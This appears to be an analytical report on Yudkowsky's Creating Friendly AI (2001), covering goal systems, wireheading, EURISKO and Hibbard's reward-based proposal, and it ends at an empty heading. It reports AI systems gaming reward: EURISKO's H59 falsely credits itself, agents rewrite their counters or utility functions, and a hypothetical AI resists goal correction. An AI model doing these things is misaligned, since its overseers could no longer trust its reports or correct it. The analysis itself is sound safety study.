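# Yudkowsky's case against pain and pleasure as an AI's goal system in Creating Friendly AI (2001)

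## Learning from failure without pain: the AI that flashes its monitor

Friendly AI was Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an artificial intelligence that acts for the good of the people around it, and continues to do so after becoming far more intelligent than they are. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes at near-book length how programmers might design such a machine's goals. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it on 15 June 2001 as background to its own guidelines for AI projects. Yudkowsky was 21 when a draft began to circulate that April, as McCullagh reported in the *Wired* article *Making HAL Your Pal* (2001). In his announcement of the draft, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote that he had planned a small subpaper but that it took him eight months.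 He later warned visitors to his homepage not to rely on anything he had written in 2001 or earlier, a warning that the forum commenter Tiiba quoted back at him. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised the account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. The 2001 argument about pain and pleasure is separate from that account, because it concerns how an AI's goal system works, whatever its goals are.

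Yudkowsky was answering an objection he often heard, that any superintelligence will maximise its own pleasure and minimise its own pain because nothing else would be rational. He took this to rest on two premises, that pleasure and pain are the ultimate goals of the human mind and that every mind needs them. He mainly disputed the second, but he also thought the first too simple, because the anticipation of pleasure sways a human decision and the pleasure itself arrives too late to affect it.

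### Goals as predictions

*Creating Friendly AI* calls something a *supergoal* if an agent values it for its own sake, and a *subgoal* if the agent values it only because the agent expects it to lead to a supergoal. Someone who opens a car door to drive to work is pursuing a subgoal, and would no longer have that reason to open the door if the office closed.

*Desirability* is the degree to which the agent predicts that an event will lead to the supergoal. It passes back from a predicted outcome to the events that lead to it. If a state has a desirability of 14.81, and an event has an 83% chance of bringing that state about, the event gets a desirability of 12.29. An action gains desirability from an outcome only if the agent believes that taking the action makes the outcome more likely than not taking it, so a mere association between the two isn't enough.

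Yudkowsky calls a goal system *cleanly causal* when it contains only supergoals, beliefs and decisions, so that every subgoal is a belief about what causes what. In his example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. Correcting this belief changes its behaviour without any change to its goal, because the mind has no separate liking for fire to remove.

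*Reinforcement learning* is the more familiar way to make a machine learn from its results. The system tries actions, receives a number called the *reward* after them, and shifts towards whatever has brought high rewards before. Designers train or build the system to make the reward large. They decide what brings reward, and the system works out how to get it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a response to a later chapter by Yudkowsky, Hibbard (2006) described reinforcement learning as just a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, and added that Yudkowsky makes the same separation. Yudkowsky's supergoals are indeed motives and his subgoals are means, but his design has a different standard of success. A reward learner, as designers usually set it up, receives its standard as a number, while Yudkowsky's AI has a description of some state of the world and a set of beliefs about how to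 get there.

Pain and pleasure look a good deal like reward, which is why it matters whether a mind can do without them.

### What pain is for

Yudkowsky describes pain, at its most basic, as negative feedback on a mental event. When a mental event leads to harm outside the mind, pain makes that event less likely to happen again. The feedback has to act on something in the mind, because pain can't reprogram the outside world. In humans, pain also signals damage and pulls attention away from whatever the person was thinking about. It continues even when there is nothing to correct, and unending pain can drive someone insane. This looks like bad design, but Yudkowsky guesses that it seldom mattered, because people hurt that badly in the ancestral environment probably died soon anyway.

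Yudkowsky argues that evolution produced something as crude as pain because deliberate self-correction wasn't available. An animal can't correct its mistakes on purpose unless it can think about them, and animals needed feedback long before any of them could do that. By the time general intelligence arrived, a complete automatic system was already in place, and replacing it would have taken many simultaneous mutations. Automatic feedback is therefore an enormous gain for an organism that can't reason and had no feedback before, but he argues that it is no improvement for a general intelligence that already has a motive to correct itself. He infers this history from general evolutionary principles, and a biologist might want more evidence. The design claim can stand without the history, though, because one can ask whether something else could do pain's job regardless of how pain originated.

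Yudkowsky's first candidate for learning without pain is deliberate correction. An AI crossing a room gets distracted and slips on a banana peel. It reasons that the distraction made it step on the peel, that this delayed it, and that the same thing could happen again. So it raises the priority of the heuristics (its internal rules of thumb) that had been prompting it to look at the floor, and lowers the priority of those that distracted it. If it broke a toe in the fall, it reasons that more stress on the fracture would make it worse at crossing rooms in future, so it walks carefully and arranges a repair. After a success, it can give more computing power to the heuristics that helped.

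All of this feedback is a subgoal. The AI adjusts itself because it predicts that doing so will get it across more rooms, so it has no reason to make an adjustment that would achieve nothing. Yudkowsky suggests that deliberate feedback might also lead an AI to work on a method that nearly succeeded, whereas simple automatic reinforcement would only make the AI less likely to use it. His claim is about what pain does, and the banana peel example doesn't address whether such an AI would feel anything when it broke its toe.

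This example's obvious weakness is that it assumes a very sophisticated AI, one that can inspect itself, find the heuristic responsible for a failure and reduce that heuristic's influence. A primitive system couldn't do this, so Yudkowsky offers a second example that requires no self-inspection.

### Two silent flashes

An AI has a camera and a microphone in a room with unshuttered windows. It can reason in general terms but knows almost nothing about what it sees. It can measure only the total red, green and blue light reaching the camera and the total volume of sound. It also controls a computer monitor near the camera. Its goal is to make a loud noise, perhaps because a programmer set this as a puzzle.

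During a thunderstorm one night, the AI notices that a swell of sound often follows a spike of light of a certain colour by one to thirty seconds, and that the sound is louder and comes sooner after brighter spikes. It already knows that changing the picture on the monitor changes the light at the camera. It forms the hypothesis, obviously wrong to a human, that spikes of light cause noise and that flashing the monitor should therefore produce some.

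In Yudkowsky's example, the AI is 80% confident that a spike in light causes noise. If that is true, a spike produces noise 95% of the time. The AI gives the remaining 20% to the possibility that light and noise share a third cause, as they in fact do (lightning). In that case, flashing the monitor has no effect. A noise has a value of 100 and a flash -1. There is also a 1% chance that real lightning strikes at the right moment, with a 95% chance of thunder if it does.

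The expected value of flashing, before its cost, is then

100 × (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.95) = 76.19.

Sitting still has an expected value of 100 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95 because of the stray lightning. After subtracting that 0.95 and the disutility of 1, flashing is ahead by 74.24, so the AI flashes its monitor. The camera picks up the light, but no noise follows.

Yudkowsky argues that the AI can stop flashing its monitor without anything like frustration, because Bayes' theorem is enough. The theorem is the rule for revising a probability according to how well each hypothesis predicted what happened. Suppose there are a hundred possible worlds in which the AI has just flashed. The hypothesis is true and there is a noise in 76 of them, it is true but by bad luck there is no noise in 4, and it is false and there is no noise in the other 20. (Stray lightning can be ignored in this step,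 because the camera would register a brighter spike than the monitor could make.) Silence rules out the 76. The hypothesis is true in 4 of the remaining 24 worlds, so its probability is now one in six.

The same step is quicker to calculate with odds. Silence is twenty times more likely if the hypothesis is false than if it is true, so each flash followed by silence divides the odds of the hypothesis by twenty.

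| | Odds that light causes noise | Probability | Expected value of a flash | Advantage over sitting still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first flash | 4 to 1 | 80% | 76.19 | 74.24 |
| After one silent flash | 1 to 5 | 16.7% | 16.63 | 14.68 |
| After two silent flashes | 1 to 100 | 0.99% | 1.88 | −0.07 |

So the AI flashes its monitor once more, fails again to produce a loud noise, and stops trying. Its goal system still assigns a loud noise the same value as before, and nothing has punished the AI for flashing the monitor. Only its belief that flashing leads to a noise has changed. Because a subgoal in this design is just a belief about what leads to what, the AI no longer has the subgoal of flashing the monitor.

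The resulting behaviour is quite lifelike. An AI that began 99% sure would flash its monitor four times before stopping, and Yudkowsky might call the last two or so flashes incredulous. If a broader theory predicted the mistaken hypothesis, that theory loses credibility too. The AI's confidence never quite reaches zero, so it stops only because each flash has some disutility. Had that disutility been 0.90, the AI in the original example would have tried a third time.

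### The AI that grows fond of flashes

Yudkowsky contrasts this with a goal system that runs on association. Desirability spreads between things that resemble or accompany one another, and later events don't remove it. In the same room, an AI with this system wants noise, sees lightning together with thunder, and comes to want spikes of light too. It then flashes the monitor on and off, and the absence of noise doesn't change its behavior.

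This is the book's clearest example of a goal drifting. The light began as a sign that noise was coming, and the AI ended up wanting the light for its own sake. The drift resembles wireheading, in which an internal indicator of success replaces the goal it was meant to track, although here the light is outside the AI.

An ordinary reinforcement learner, rewarded for noise and penalized 1 for each flash, would also stop flashing, so the associative AI shouldn't be read as an example of reinforcement learning. Suppose the learner initially values a flash at 75 and, after each try, moves its estimate halfway towards the actual result, which is always −1. The estimate falls to 37, then 18, then 8.5, and drops below zero after the seventh silent flash. This learner is slower than the Bayesian one and has no model of why flashing fails, but it doesn't go on valuing flashing. The monitor example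 therefore shows that explicit reward is unnecessary here, but gives no reason to think that a system with reward would have gone wrong.

Yudkowsky also made three broader "strong claims" for goal systems of his kind, as a challenge to the reader. He claimed that they produce many useful behaviours which an associative system would need special effort to match, that they can do anything an associative system can do and do it equally well, and that they never need significantly more computation. The monitor example supports the first claim. The other two cover every possible feature and every possible case, so one example can't establish them. The claim about computation looks the weakest, because Yudkowsky himself allowed that keeping every subgoal up to date might be intractable, in which case the AI would have to approximate.

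### Is it worth trying again?

Yudkowsky also believed that an AI that looked ahead to all its later attempts would make the same choices as one that considered only the next flash. He said he couldn't be bothered to prove it, and promised to name in the book anyone who settled the question.

For the monitor, the answer depends on how many noises the AI wants. If it wants only one, Yudkowsky is right. Each silent flash lowers the odds that the next will make a noise, so once a flash has a negative expected value, all later ones do too. But if the AI would also like a second noise afterwards, a third flash is worth trying. By itself, that flash has an expected loss of 0.07, but it also has a 0.94% chance of revealing a dependable way to make noise, worth about 93 each time the AI uses it again. A single later use adds 0.88 to the expected value of trying, which outweighs the loss. An AI that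 looks only one step ahead gives up too soon because it ignores the value of what it could learn.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI made only of goals and predictions can keep exploring despite repeated failures, if it expects curiosity to succeed only rarely. He was answering people who asked whether curiosity would have to be a drive in its own right, since a mere subgoal would wither after a few failures. Suppose the programmers truthfully tell the AI that curiosity succeeds about once in a thousand tries, and that a success is enormously valuable. Each failure is then only weak evidence against this belief, because the AI expected to fail nearly every time. A failure multiplies the odds that the belief is true by 0.999, whereas each silent flash of the monitor divided the odds by twenty. A belief that starts at 98% is still at 97% after 416 failures in a row and at 90% after 1,694. It takes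 6,086 to bring it down to 10%.

Whether the AI acts on the belief depends on the value of a discovery. At 90% confidence, if each attempt uses up 1 unit of value, a discovery has to be worth more than about 1,100 units to justify the next try. If it is worth that much, the AI would look to an observer very much like a creature that explores because it enjoys exploring.

Yudkowsky also uses Bayes' theorem to explain where the 98% comes from. Suppose the AI initially gives only a 10% chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It also thinks its programmers would say that it does in 90% of the worlds where this is true, and in one in ten thousand of the worlds where it is false. Of 100,000 possible worlds, the programmers make the statement in 9,000 where it is true and 9 where it is false. On hearing it, the AI moves from 10% to 99.9%. Yudkowsky says the numbers are arbitrary. The mechanism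 is sound, but how well it works depends on how much the AI already trusts the people talking to it.

### What the AI had before the storm

That trust is one of many things Yudkowsky's AI has before it learns anything. In the monitor example, it can already reason and pick out spikes and swells from raw light and sound, and it knows how its own monitor affects the camera. It also understands the difference between one event causing another and two events sharing a cause, and has sensible probabilities for each.

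The example needs all of these. If the AI had never thought of a common cause and gave its only hypothesis a probability of 100%, it could not learn from failure, because Bayes' theorem only shifts probability between hypotheses the AI already has. It would attribute every lack of response to the 5% chance of failure and keep flashing its monitor.

This does little to weaken Yudkowsky's answer to the objection that every mind needs pain and pleasure. One coherent design that learns from failure without them is enough to refute that claim. His design is coherent, and its arithmetic is correct. Anyone who still thinks that all intelligence must pursue pleasure has to show where pleasure enters the calculation.

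The example is much weaker as a guide to what people will build. Somebody has to get the hypotheses, priors and causal model into the machine, and the example doesn't show that this is possible without reward training, which developers of present-day language models use. It also doesn't show what a mind shaped by reward would want, since a system needn't pursue the signal that trains it. In humans, the one general intelligence Yudkowsky had to study, feedback came before reasoning. By his own account, human reasoning arrived late, on top of an automatic feedback system that had been running for a very long time, and has never been free of that system.

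## The pleasure counter, EURISKO and the edited goal: three cases of wireheading in the book

The idea of wireheading comes from experiments that triggered an animal's feedback system directly. In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds put an electrode in a rat's brain and missed the area he was aiming for. As Thompson recounts in *James Olds* (1999), the rat kept going back to wherever it had last received a shock. After 24 hours without food, one rat learned to run partway down an arm of a maze to get the shock, and it always stopped there instead of going on to the food at the end.

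Olds and Milner (1954) reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. In later experiments, rats could stimulate their own brains by stepping on a pedal. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) described a rat that did this more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. To reach the pedal, well-fed rats crossed a grid that gave painful shocks to their feet, and they tolerated stronger shocks than hungry rats would for food.

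Pressing the pedal is evidence that the rats wanted the current, but it doesn't show how much they enjoyed it. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, treats "wanting" a reward and "liking" it as separable processes in the brain. That fits Yudkowsky's remark that pleasure itself comes too late to affect a decision, although a rat might want the current without anticipating any pleasure.

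The word "wireheading" comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, where it means running an electric current into the pleasure centres of the brain. In his story *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), a detective investigates a man who seems to have starved to death while doing this.

Yudkowsky took the word "wirehead" from Niven and used it in three ways. A *wirehead AI* has replaced its supergoal with an indicator, meaning any internal signal, counter or label that records success. The *wirehead fallacy* is the belief that every sufficiently intelligent mind must value pleasure above all else. The *wirehead problem* is a design fault that lets either an indicator take over as the goal or some part of the system give itself a high value. He rejected the fallacy but took the problem seriously, so his claim that an AI need not wirehead is compatible with some AIs doing it.

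### The mind that fills solar systems with a number

Some of Yudkowsky's critics argued that pain and pleasure are part of any goal system by definition. In their view, a machine that pursues goals needs something that registers success, and it will come to value that more than the goals themselves. The critics seemed to imagine a mind with a pleasure counter that records how many goals the mind has achieved. The mind decides that its real goal is to raise the counter, and it consumes whole solar systems to store ever larger numbers.

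Yudkowsky first replied that an AI doesn't need a separate mechanism to notice success. Humans feel pleasure automatically when they succeed, but an AI could simply think that it has finished the job. This refutes the idea that every mind must contain something like a pleasure centre. But the thought is still an indicator inside the AI, and a critic could say that the AI will come to want the thought.

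He then asked where this process would end. If every indicator replaced the thing it indicated, the mind's beliefs about its counter would replace the counter as the goal, because they indicate what the counter reads. The mind would settle for believing that the number is large, then for believing that it believes this, and by that point it would have no use for the solar systems.

This is a good answer to the claim that indicators always replace goals. The critic needs the replacement to happen only once, but hasn't said why it would stop there. Some machines would have a reason to stop. An engineer could build a machine that always takes the action it predicts will put the largest number in a particular memory register. A false belief that the number is large doesn't make it large, so the machine has no reason to move on from the register to its beliefs about the register. The rats also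 stopped at one physical signal. Thompson quotes Olds as saying that when the experimenter turned off the current, a rat pressed the lever about seven times and went to sleep.

The regress would still be little help to the machine's owner, because a machine that is satisfied with believing its counter is high may leave the solar systems alone but won't do any useful work.

Yudkowsky's remaining and most important reply concerns how an AI chooses between futures. When the AI imagines a future in which its goal system has broken down and given it huge amounts of pleasure, it reacts with "Uh oh" rather than "Oh boy!", because it judges that future by how well it fulfils the goals the AI has now, not by whether its future self will report that its goals have been fulfilled.

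In an example invented for this report, an AI has a counter that normally records how many people it has helped, and it is choosing between two plans.

| Plan | People helped | Later counter reading | Score by the present goal of helping people | Score by the later reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a clinic | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rewrite the counter | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The AI runs the clinic if it scores the plans by its present goal, and rewrites the counter if it scores them by the later reading. It makes the same predictions either way, so the difference doesn't come from intelligence. Better foresight would only make the AI more certain of its choice, whether it wants to help people or to get a high reading.

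The reply therefore depends on the AI's present goal. If that goal is a high reading on the counter, the AI can follow Yudkowsky's rule exactly, judging both plans by its present goal, and it will still rewrite the counter. Later theorists have put the rule into mathematical form, but it prevents wireheading only if the goal is already about the world. The rule is enough to refute the claim that every AI must wirehead, but the designer still has to supply such a goal.

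Yudkowsky sometimes wrote as though pleasure could not control any AI. When people asked him whether an AI might find curiosity more interesting than Friendliness, he thought some of them were imagining pulses of positive feedback that strengthen whatever thoughts the AI is having. He answered that an AI chooses whatever it expects to fulfil its supergoals, and that neither pleasure nor the anticipation of pleasure controls it. He added that positive feedback should not be able to alter a supergoal. This is a sensible requirement for his own design, but another builder could ignore it.

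In a more careful passage, Yudkowsky argued that an AI is no more likely to start favouring itself than to start favouring an arbitrary tadpole in a puddle. He conceded that this isn't strictly true of malfunctions, which are more likely to involve something inside the AI than a tadpole, such as when an AI starts valuing an indicator instead of what it indicates. He still thought such a fault was no more likely than any other to survive the AI's own scrutiny.

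### The rule that took the credit

The pleasure counter is an imaginary case, but something similar had already happened in a program called EURISKO. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program searched for new concepts in fields from mathematics to chip design, and for new heuristics to guide the search. It gave each concept and heuristic a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, which was supposed to reflect its usefulness.

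EURISKO designed fleets for a spaceship war game. After many simulated battles, it lowered the Worth score of energy guns from 500 to 100, because ships could carry enough armour to make the guns harmless. Its fleets won the game's national tournament in 1981 and 1982.

One of the first heuristics EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't work out what it was doing so well. When they monitored it, they found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a conjecture of high Worth.

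H59 was a rule with no goals and no picture of the future, so it didn't decide to cheat. It scored well because EURISKO gave credit to any rule whose name was on the list. In the pleasure counter case, by contrast, a mind considers its situation and changes its purpose. Yudkowsky's best reply concerns a mind of that sort, which can foresee the result and reject it. Nothing in EURISKO could do that, and H59 scored well without being useful.

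The bug was hard to fix because EURISKO's rules could change any of its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) lists this as one of only two historical examples of wireheading by a machine, both from EURISKO. In the other, Lenat would leave the program running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its own rules so that making no errors was worth as much as making discoveries, which let it succeed by doing nothing. Unlike H59, which falsified the record, the program had changed the standard of success.

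Yudkowsky thought that sealing off the goal system, as Lenat had done, would probably work in the early stages of any AI. He didn't expect it to last, because he was planning for an AI that could read and rewrite all of its own code. He compared a sealed goal to a piece of code that makes an AI believe the sky is green whatever its camera shows. A young AI would go on believing this, but one that had learned to examine its own beliefs would notice the anomaly and remove it. Programmers who tried to prevent this would need a second restriction to protect the first, and a third to protect the second.

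Yudkowsky wanted an AI that had full access to its goals and no wish to spoil them. He compared it to Gandhi, who could have chosen to become evil but cared about the people this would have hurt.

Yampolskiy agrees that hiding or hardwiring the reward is likely to work for systems below human level and to backfire with superintelligent ones. A superintelligent system might break the protection, get someone else to do it, or pressure its designers. But he doesn't think the AI's own preferences solve the problem. He concludes that wireheading in sufficiently capable self-improving systems remains unsolved, although many people believe such machines will choose not to do it.

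Instead of sealing off code, Yudkowsky proposed that the programmers tell the AI that changes to its goal system are probably harmful. The AI then treats any action that explicitly refers to the goal system as a possible problem, and doesn't act if it can't predict the consequences. At first this works like Lenat's ban. As the AI gets better at prediction, it can tell harmful changes from improvements, so the ban loosens about when the AI needs more freedom.

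A check for explicit references to the goal system could easily have missed H59. That rule didn't alter the code that calculated Worth. It added a name to a list of discoverers, which looks like ordinary bookkeeping, and the score rose as a result. To catch it, the AI would have to know what the list was for and notice that the new entry was false.

### What a goal says and how a machine stores it

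Yudkowsky proposed how an AI could know what such things are for. He distinguished a goal's *content* (what the goal specifies) from its *representation* (the code and memory that store it). An AI can protect the representation for the sake of the content.

An AI that wants to help people has a good reason to keep its memory of that goal intact, because it will help fewer people if the memory becomes corrupted. This reasoning isn't circular, although the goal may seem to be justifying itself. Yudkowsky's example of real circularity is a man who collects hamburgers and, when asked why he cares about them so much, answers that if he didn't, he would end up with far fewer hamburgers. His answer gives no reason to care about hamburgers in the first place. But someone who refuses a lobotomy because they value their intelligence isn't arguing in a circle, even though they use their frontal lobes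 to make the decision, because their brain is a means to something they value. The AI's memory of its goal is likewise a means to helping people.

The distinction also explains why a subgoal shouldn't promote itself as H59 did. Suppose an AI estimates that a subgoal has a 90% chance of leading to its parent goal. If it changed the stored figure to 100%, it would spend more time on the subgoal and less on its other goals, but the real chance would still be 90%. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that looks far enough ahead would have no desire to make the change, because it judges every action only by how well it serves the supergoal.

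That conclusion is right for a cleanly causal goal system, in which subgoals are only beliefs about what leads to what. But EURISKO's rules could write directly to its records, and no higher process checked whether a change served the program's overall purpose.

### Three ways to want the same thing

An AI that protects its goals in this way could still have stated them badly. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that stores its idea of Friendliness as concept G0025, which contains a description such as "fulfil requests, don't violate volitions" (a volition is roughly what a person wants). He compares three things the AI might think it is trying to achieve.

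| What the AI is trying to achieve | If it considers swapping in an easier goal | If the programmers correct the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever concept G0025 contains | The swap counts as success | It has no objection unless the new content is harder to satisfy |
| The description exactly as it stands | The swap counts as failure | It resists |
| The real thing that the description tries to capture | The swap counts as failure | It treats the correction as information |

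An AI that is trying to satisfy whatever G0025 contains can wirehead by editing the concept. It imagines a future in which G0025 has been edited to contain something easy to satisfy, tests that future against the edited concept, and finds that it passes. Yudkowsky's rule about present goals doesn't prevent this, because satisfying whatever G0025 contains is the AI's present goal.

Fixing the description removes that loophole but creates another difficulty. Suppose the AI has three supergoals and its programmers want to delete one. The AI expects its future self to pursue all three if it refuses, but only two if it agrees. Because it judges the change by its present goals, it refuses, even if the third goal came from a typing error.

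Yudkowsky's solution is *external reference semantics*, in which the AI treats its stated goal as a fallible description of something outside itself. An AI can edit its concept of the sky from blue to green, but the sky will stay blue. He wanted it to think of Friendliness the same way, as something it could be wrong about and couldn't change by editing its concept of it.

The AI then treats the programmers' statements about Friendliness as evidence, just like their statement that curiosity is useful. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that was 90% sure something was Friendly becomes 99.9% sure it isn't after the programmers say it isn't. It accepts the correction because its goal is to get Friendliness right, so it needs no separate goal of obeying programmers.

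The AI also considers doubt about its goal when making choices. If a future has a 90% chance of fitting the description of the goal, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, then the future has a 90% × 90% = 81% chance of meeting the AI's actual goal. This assumes that the two chances are independent, and it ignores futures that turn out well by luck even though the description is wrong.

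The doubt usually makes no difference, because it lowers the value of every option equally, but it does count against any action that would stop the AI from learning more. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks its programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Such an AI has a reason to ask them and not to get rid of them.

The comparison with the sky has a weakness, though. An AI that mistakenly believes a hot stove is cool will soon learn otherwise from its sensors, but no sensor measures Friendliness. An AI with a wrong idea of Friendliness will mostly find out from what people tell it, so much depends on how it understands their messages.

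### The programmer as an indicator

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a comic dialogue. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI announces that it will turn the universe into copies of him. When he protests that he meant something else, the AI doesn't care, because changing its goal would lead to fewer copies.

The programmer then tries a patch that makes the AI defer to him. It concludes that its real supergoal must be to maximise his satisfaction with its goal system, so it offers to rewire his brain to make him as satisfied as possible and plans to convert whole galaxies into satisfied brains. He objects that the things he is satisfied *with* are what matter. The AI agrees that he is dissatisfied now, but says he will soon be satisfied.

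This is wireheading, though the indicator is in the programmer's head rather than the AI's. His satisfaction was useful as a sign that the AI had understood him, but the patch made it the goal. In a later version of the dialogue, the AI accepts the correction because it treats his words as evidence of what a sane version of him would want, but it has already transformed the Midwest. The last version is the first in which it thinks of checking with him before it acts.

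Yudkowsky warned that a more respectable design could fail in the same way as the patched AI. A programmer might give each supergoal a number, call it a probability, and let certain events raise or lower it. Unless the programmer defines this very carefully, Yudkowsky wrote, the supergoals will probably turn out to be mere proxies for whatever signals adjust them.

Suppose the words "You have been Friendly", typed at a keyboard, raise an AI's estimate that it has done well, and the AI finds a way to type them itself. An AI that understands the message as evidence of what its programmers think has no reason to type it, because its own typing isn't evidence of their views, but for an AI whose real goal is a high estimate, typing the message is the best thing it can do. As long as neither AI can reach the keyboard, both will work hard to earn the message, and a programmer who sees only their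 behaviour may be unable to tell them apart.

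## Reward-maximising agents in theory: Hibbard's proposal and the rocks-and-diamonds world

Some of Yudkowsky's contemporaries wanted to base an AI on reward or feelings. Hibbard (2001) proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* that human happiness should be the machine's built-in value. He wanted machines to love people rather than follow rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might search them for loopholes as a lawyer would.

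In Hibbard's proposal, engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. These machines could also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as reward. Hibbard warned that maximising average happiness might reinforce behaviour that killed unhappy people, and he thought it very dangerous to give a machine any values in its own interest.

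### Smiles and smiley faces

In a 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard called this scenario contradictory because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered in the email *Re: Two draft papers* that an AI is its code, so it doesn't review that code and reject it for doing the wrong thing. A young AI can't make trillions of smiley faces, so nobody can teach it at that stage that they don't count. Once it can make them, the smiley faces vastly outnumber people's frowns.

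Yudkowsky (2006), in a second message in the same thread, distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them. Suppose the training data contain three human smiles, labelled as good examples, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled as bad ones. The rules "count human smiles" and "count human smiles and smiley faces" both fit all fifteen labels. A more intelligent AI will see more clearly that a smiley face differs from a smile, but the labels don't determine whether the difference matters.

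By then Hibbard had changed his design. In a message to the thread, Hibbard (2006) rejected hard-wired recognition but kept happiness as the basic reward. In a 2004 paper he had proposed two learning processes. One would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. The other would learn how to make people happy. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, since the AI might build tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" In a third reply, Hibbard (2006) countered that people largely agree about what counts as human, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn this consensus if it was rewarded for agreeing with people.

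Hibbard was right that one example proves nothing about reinforcement learning in general, and he repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for a general argument. He was probably also right that a very capable AI would know what people mean by happiness. But this knowledge helps only if the reward depends on it. An AI can know that nobody would call a smiley face happy and still receive reward for making one, because its recogniser counts the face as happy. Continued learning is better than hard-wiring because people can correct the mistake after the first few smiley faces. This fails if the AI expects the correction to reduce its reward and is able to prevent it.

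Yudkowsky wasn't defending his own 2001 design either. In his second message he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in the book that he would still call correct, except perhaps a rederivation of a standard result about the value of information. He did stand by some of its criticisms of other methods. He therefore no longer supported external reference semantics, his remedy for badly stated goals, although that doesn't show what was wrong with it.

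### Would the goal freeze or drift?

In *Re: FAI and SSSM* (2002), Hibbard had already answered a critic who objected that a simple reinforcement system would "flash-freeze" once it could rewrite itself. Hibbard welcomed the prospect. He argued that the system would predict how each change affected its values and refuse any that harmed them, so it would go on serving human happiness. He noted that Ben Goertzel had the opposite worry, that the values might drift.

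Goertzel was designing an AI called Novamente, which had a component for feelings and goals. Goertzel (2002) discussed Yudkowsky's book in *Novamente goal system*. Novamente had no built-in hierarchy with Friendliness at the top, but Goertzel thought its programmers could approximate one by constantly feeding activation to a goal called MaximizeFriendliness and encouraging the system to treat its other goals as special cases of that goal.

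He doubted that even this would keep an AI Friendly. If the AI makes a small mistake while rewriting itself and becomes slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it will use that poorer judgement to assess the next rewrite, and the errors may accumulate. If each rewrite preserved 99% of the AI's accuracy, 100 rewrites would leave about 37%. Goertzel considered adding a second goal of never letting the concept of Friendliness change, but thought this would be very hard because each concept in such a mind gets its meaning from its relations to all the others, and a major rewrite changes many of those relations.

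Goertzel's tentative answer was to keep the AI in constant contact with Friendly people, since people tend to keep their concepts in line with those of the people around them. He didn't claim this would be enough. This approach resembles Yudkowsky's reliance on programmers as a source of evidence, but Goertzel was less confident that the AI would still understand the evidence after many rewrites.

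### A chess player that can rewrite its goal

Later theorists worked out when an agent would protect its goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues imagined an intelligent program that plays chess by typing its moves. Its utility function scores outcomes from 0 to 1, but a bug in the interface lets the program type a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1.

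They compared three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function, but predicts its later actions as if rewriting itself would not change them. A realistic agent also uses its current function, and it correctly predicts how its rewritten self will act.

Suppose, for illustration, that good play is worth 0.6 a move under the original function and careless play 0.1, and that each move counts for 90% as much as the one before it. An endless series of equally good moves is then worth ten times as much as the first move alone. The table covers the moves that follow the decision.

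| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | What the theorems establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replacing it is optimal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | The agent is indifferent and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | The agent makes only harmless changes |

The hedonistic result follows because no function can return more than 1. The ignorant agent is indifferent because replacing the function changes neither its predictions nor its scoring. An optimal realistic agent won't choose a next self that would act worse by the original standard, because that choice would lower its present score. The next self therefore also acts optimally by the original standard, and the same argument applies to the self after that.

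This is the mathematical form of Yudkowsky's reply that an AI would react to a future of empty pleasure with "Uh oh". It also shows that the agent must both judge by its present goals and foresee how the change will affect its behaviour; the ignorant agent does only the first. Everitt and colleagues set out to formalise Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, so the parallel with the 2001 book is not evidence that it influenced them.

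Like Yudkowsky's reply, the theorem doesn't cover an agent that tampers with the source of its reward. The chess player's original goal is to receive reward. A realistic player won't replace that goal, but it might alter the chess program so that it sends a reward of 1 without a win.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIjs*, simulated an agent that made the opposite choice from the realistic one. The agent could plan six steps ahead, and it searched a maze normally for a dispenser of reward until a tile that would let it modify itself came within that range. It then gave up the search and went straight to the tile. From then on, everything it observed brought the maximum reward, and it stopped doing anything useful.

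The realistic agent's guarantee also assumes perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that the guarantee fails for agents with limited rationality. This gives some support to Goertzel, who worried about an AI that makes small mistakes.

### Rocks and diamonds

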